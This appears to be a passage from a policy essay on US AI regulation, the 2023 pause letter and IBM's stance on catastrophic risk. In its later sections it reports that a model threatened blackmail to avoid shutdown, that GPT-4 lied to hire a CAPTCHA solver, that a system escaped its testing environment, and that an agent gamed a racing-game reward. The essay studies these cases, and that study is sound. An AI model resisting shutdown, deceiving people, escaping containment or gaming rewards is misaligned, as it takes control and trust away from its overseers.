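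In June 2026 a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, proposed to override state laws on model development for three years. It also proposed a voluntary federal testing programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the bill could override three state laws on frontier developers. The bill would override state laws without requiring developers to hold a licence, which was close to what IBM had wanted since 2023.

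The federal government was already testing models before release. On 5 May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow such tests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. According to PYMNTS, 5 May was also the day of Krishna's Fox Business interview, in which he accepted government judgments that took days or weeks.

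He was probably accepting review before release, because he worried that a "bloated bureaucracy" would slow American companies down, and a slow review does that mainly if the release has to wait for it. He did not say what should happen if the government judged a model too dangerous. If officials can only advise, the developer can still release it, but if they can refuse, the review amounts to a licence for that model, however quickly they decide.

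President Trump's executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that the government could neither approve nor block a launch. The White House finished a testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asking which models it covered.

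This secrecy bears directly on IBM's warning about capture. A few large companies can gain influence over the rules without a licensing regime, whereas under a licensing law smaller companies could at least have read and challenged published criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, but not IBM, reached an accord with a White House task force. They agreed in December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

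Congress, meanwhile, was moving towards formal powers over AI. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, Representative Erin Houchin said in a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models and a provision overriding state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). IBM had asked for the override and spoken in favour of a duty of care, but the power to block models came close to the licensing it rejected.

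By 4 December there were three main proposals, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. The table sets them beside Altman's plan.

| Proposal | Who checks the model | Government power over release |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's plan, 2023 | Independent auditors, against set safety standards | Grants and withdraws licences |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Must approve an advanced model before release |
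| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block a model it finds unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of what Krishna opposed. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime", though they add that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. The SAFE AI Act would go further than Altman's plan in some respects, requiring tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Krishna had offered liability as part of the alternative to licensing, but this draft would impose it together with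 a power to block models. Montgomery had asked Congress in June 2023 to override stronger state laws, but none of the three bills would do so.

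## The pause letter and warnings of catastrophe

Altman wanted licences mainly for models that nobody had built yet. Others thought developers should stop building more powerful models until they knew how to make them safe, and called for a pause in March 2023.

### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories would not act quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

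Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols during the pause, and outside experts would audit them. A system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted governments to set up an AI regulator, track large pools of computing power and make companies liable for harm. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

The request was narrower than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, explained that the pause would not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. At the May hearing, Hawley still described it as a moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him but added that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", according to the Senate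 Judiciary Committee's record. He cared more about deployment and did not want anyone to release a system to something like 100 million people without outside review.

The letter raised several fears, including propaganda, job losses and the loss of control over civilisation. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May, addressed only extinction. It said that reducing this risk should be "a global priority", on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability, date or policy, so people could sign it and still oppose a pause, as Altman did. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

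### The case for acting before the harm is visible

Brauner and Chan, who had helped to write the statement, set out the reasoning behind it in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). They began with harms that had already happened. One health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm used past spending to measure need, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom the health system had historically spent less. Nobody had intended this, and Brauner and Chan concluded that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they want.

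Competition makes the problem worse because it rewards companies for releasing systems before testing them properly. Brauner and Chan cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users after a rushed release.

They then asked what would happen if both problems remained while AI overtook people at planning, persuasion and inventing technology. Companies would replace expensive workers with AI systems and give those systems more freedom to act. Over time, AI could run much of the economy and the armed forces. If its goals differed from people's goals, people might no longer be able to correct it, because it would be better than them at the skills needed to regain control. Since each step towards that point could look like an ordinary business decision, a regulator who waited for a clearly harmful use would act too late.

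Brauner and Chan thought that even twenty years was little time to build the international institutions this would require. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, drew a comparison with COVID-19 in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, saying that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before the disease arrived.

The argument supports starting early on audits and institutions more than it supports stopping at GPT-4. It rests on forecasts about systems that did not exist, and it does not show that six months would have been enough to learn how to control them. But it explains why a lack of past catastrophes is poor evidence of safety.

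### IBM's case against a pause

At the end of her written testimony, Montgomery told the Senate that a six-month pause was unnecessary because "these systems are within our control today, as are the solutions". She and Rossi made the same point in their article that month. They accepted that the people behind the letter had good intentions, but thought a pause could do damage. They argued that training can improve a system, so it has to be part of any responsible approach. They also worried that companies were already giving less priority to AI ethics, and that a pause on top of this would lead to "additional harm and setbacks".

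The point about training would be a strong objection to a ban on all training, but the signatories had asked only for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Developers could have kept retraining GPT-4 and less powerful systems to make them safer. Montgomery and Rossi described this request accurately at first but ended by arguing against a "blanket pause on the development of AI systems". Their claim about control also missed the letter's main point, because it described the systems of the day when the signatories were worried about the next ones.

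Hawley asked Montgomery at the hearing whether she would pause development. She said she would rather use the time to prioritise ethics and responsible technology. When he suggested that a pause would help with that, she replied, "I'm not sure how practical it is to pause," without explaining why, and added that safety protocols should be a priority.

In August 2023, IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna called some fears about AI well founded and gave the example of persuasive misinformation that spreads fast. He said stopping AI would achieve nothing because bad actors would move from one country to another. He wanted governments to punish harmful uses with fines and criminal cases instead, the Lokmat Times reported.

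This is a good argument about misinformation, which people could already produce with existing models. It is less convincing about training a successor to GPT-4, which only a few organisations could afford. A propagandist could not train one by moving abroad, but a rival state might, and Altman warned the same senators that slowing American companies could let China or another country get ahead.

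Altman also rejected the letter's fixed term, which he called a "calendar-clock pause". He asked what would happen after six months, and whether everyone would then pause for another six. He thought audits and safety standards mattered more, but he expected OpenAI to one day find "something that we don't understand" and need to stop. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. The pause would therefore have required little change of plan from the company with the leading model, which weakens the objection that it was impractical.

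### What IBM said about catastrophic risk

IBM's position includes three claims that are easily confused: that a pause is impractical, that present harms deserve priority, and that catastrophic risk is negligible. A person can believe any one of these and reject the other two. For example, someone who thinks extinction is quite likely might still oppose a pause because other countries would ignore it.

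IBM argued that a pause was impractical and that present harms should come first. Montgomery and Rossi made the second point fairly mildly, asking only that people not neglect the dangers of existing systems while worrying about later ones. Montgomery went further elsewhere, saying that near-term issues were far more important.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes a fuller case for this order of priorities. It recommends spending most of the limited time and money on urgent harms, while accepting that developers must eventually work out how to give highly capable systems the right goals. This recommendation depends on having plenty of time. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician. As agents get better at research, the reason for postponing work on their goals gets weaker. The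 victims of present harms would still need help, and Brauner and Chan thought that independent audits and public oversight of computing power would help with both present harms and the longer-term problem.

Neither Krishna nor Montgomery argued in these 2023 statements that catastrophic risk as a whole was negligible. Krishna came closest in October, when he dismissed some of the more dramatic predictions as "fantastical", as Gordon and Murray reported, but he ruled out a takeover only for the next few decades. *IBM boss warns of dangers of AI* (Armitage, 2023) reported that Krishna found it "far-fetched" that AI systems could conspire to attack humans. In the same interview he took bioterrorism seriously, which could also kill a very large number of people. Eastern Eye's longer account of the interview, *AI to hit white-collar jobs more, says IBM chief*, adds that he accepted an individual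 system might malfunction.

He had also urged caution about AI that acts without human oversight. "If the consequence is massive, I would be a little cautious," he said at an IBM conference in May (Millward, 2023, *IBM Think 2023*). His forecast of a few safe decades is a reason not to impose an emergency halt, but a much weaker reason to delay building institutions if Brauner and Chan are right about how long that takes.

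Montgomery had an opportunity to address extinction directly when Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that someone might use AI, intentionally or not, to "kill all of us", and then to propose reforms. Altman tied his tests for dangerous capabilities to this scenario. Montgomery did not deny the risk, but she answered with her rules on disclosure and high-risk uses, which were not designed for it. She did not explain how they would prevent it.

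IBM's clearest denial came in early 2025, when Ruchir Puri, the chief scientist of IBM Research, said on the podcast *The Deep View: Conversations* that "definitely we are not in the camp of existential risk". Puri argued that AI would need consciousness to be an existential risk, and that a system that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) was nowhere near that point.

This does not answer Brauner and Chan, because a system can pursue the wrong goal without being conscious. Brookings gives the example of an AI agent that developers trained to collect points in a racing game. It learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A much more capable system with a badly specified goal could be dangerous for the same reason.

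Puri was more persuasive about agents' errors, which he said grow when a system acts repeatedly on its own output. He illustrated this with a figure of 0.94. An agent that gets each step right 94% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 29% of the time, if the errors are independent. He therefore wanted automatic checks while the agent works.

### IBM's safety commitments

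IBM accepted some duties that went beyond present harms. On 12 September 2023, IBM and seven other companies joined voluntary commitments that an earlier group of seven had made in July, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists internal and external testing before release, protection against cyberattacks and insider threats, labels for AI-generated content, and sharing information about risks. Such tests could uncover a severe danger, but testing and sharing the results would not by themselves oblige a company to stop.

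In May 2024 IBM went further and promised, with 15 other organisations, to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government said each company would specify when such risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, as Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported.

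IBM thus agreed to pause development as well as use if the risks became intolerable, rather than on a set date. Altman had described something similar at the hearing. The promise probably restricted IBM little. Time noted that the company built smaller models than OpenAI or Google did. It was therefore unlikely to be the first to reach an intolerable level of risk, and each company would set that level for itself. Even so, IBM would have had no reason to sign if it had considered catastrophe too speculative to plan for.

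### Whether developers stayed in control

"Within our control today" was partly right as a description of 2023. OpenAI could change GPT-4 or withdraw it, and Altman called it "a tool, not a creature". Even Marcus said of long-term risk, "I don't think that's where we are right now."

But people who can switch off a system may still be unable to predict what it will do. Marcus also called the systems of the time "difficult to control", and Montgomery and Rossi themselves warned of "a profound lack of transparency into how these systems operate". In one test that Brookings describes, researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. GPT-4 pretended to be a human with a vision impairment, although the researchers had not asked it to lie. Some of "the solutions" were also unavailable. Marcus told Hirono that nobody knew how to build a system that understands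 harm in its full breadth.

The phrase applied less well to later systems. Marcus told the senators that there were "more genies yet to come", such as machines that can substantially improve themselves, which he thought might take two years or twenty. Signs of a different problem had appeared by 2025. Brookings cites Anthropic's documentation for its Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 models, which reports that in tests a model sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's extramarital affair if he shut it down before it had finished its tasks.

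A system cannot finish a task after it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, and it does not need an instinct for survival to behave like this. Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, considers survival as a subgoal "the most dangerous scenario", according to Brookings.

In a July 2026 statement, Representative Houchin described an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Rules for deployers would be little help in such a case, because no customer is using the system during testing.

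These cases suggest that developers cannot always predict or contain their own systems, but are much weaker evidence about extinction. Brookings points out that a narrow system pursuing the wrong goal does damage only within its own field, a limit that a generally intelligent system would not have. IBM could draw some support from the narrow failures, since they suggest that governments may be able to learn from smaller harms before a disaster. The signatories could reply that developers might miss the warnings, or that a more capable system might conceal its failures. A few incidents are not enough to estimate how likely either outcome is.

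### Whether a pause could work

The signatories of the pause letter had expected people to call it impractical. They wrote that society had already "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, including human cloning and changes to human genes that children would inherit. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks nobody can ever stop a technology, but it is less reassuring about competition. Marcus called the sums at stake in AI "mindboggling", and a company that stops alone may lose some of that money to its rivals.

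Someone would also have to check that laboratories were observing a shared pause. Brauner and Chan suggested that governments monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and for what purpose, which could expose a laboratory secretly training a bigger model. This method would become less reliable as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power, the same difficulty that Altman saw in a licensing threshold.

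The Future of Life Institute later proposed a halt without a fixed term. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in September 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The institute counts 134,015 signatures. This addresses Altman's question about what happens after six months, although meeting the conditions might take decades or never happen. The companies at Seoul had also chosen a condition instead of a date, but each decides for itself whether it has met it.

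| Pause | Who stops | What they stop | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed in the 2023 letter | All laboratories | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Promised at Seoul, 2024 | Any of the 16 companies, including IBM, that reaches its own limit | Developing or deploying the system in question | Until the company can sufficiently reduce the risks |
| Proposed in the 2025 statement | All developers | Developing superintelligence | Until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

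Krishna's objection that the work would continue elsewhere applies to all three. It is strongest against the promise IBM itself made at Seoul, because if one company stopped work to keep that promise, a rival with a laxer limit might continue.
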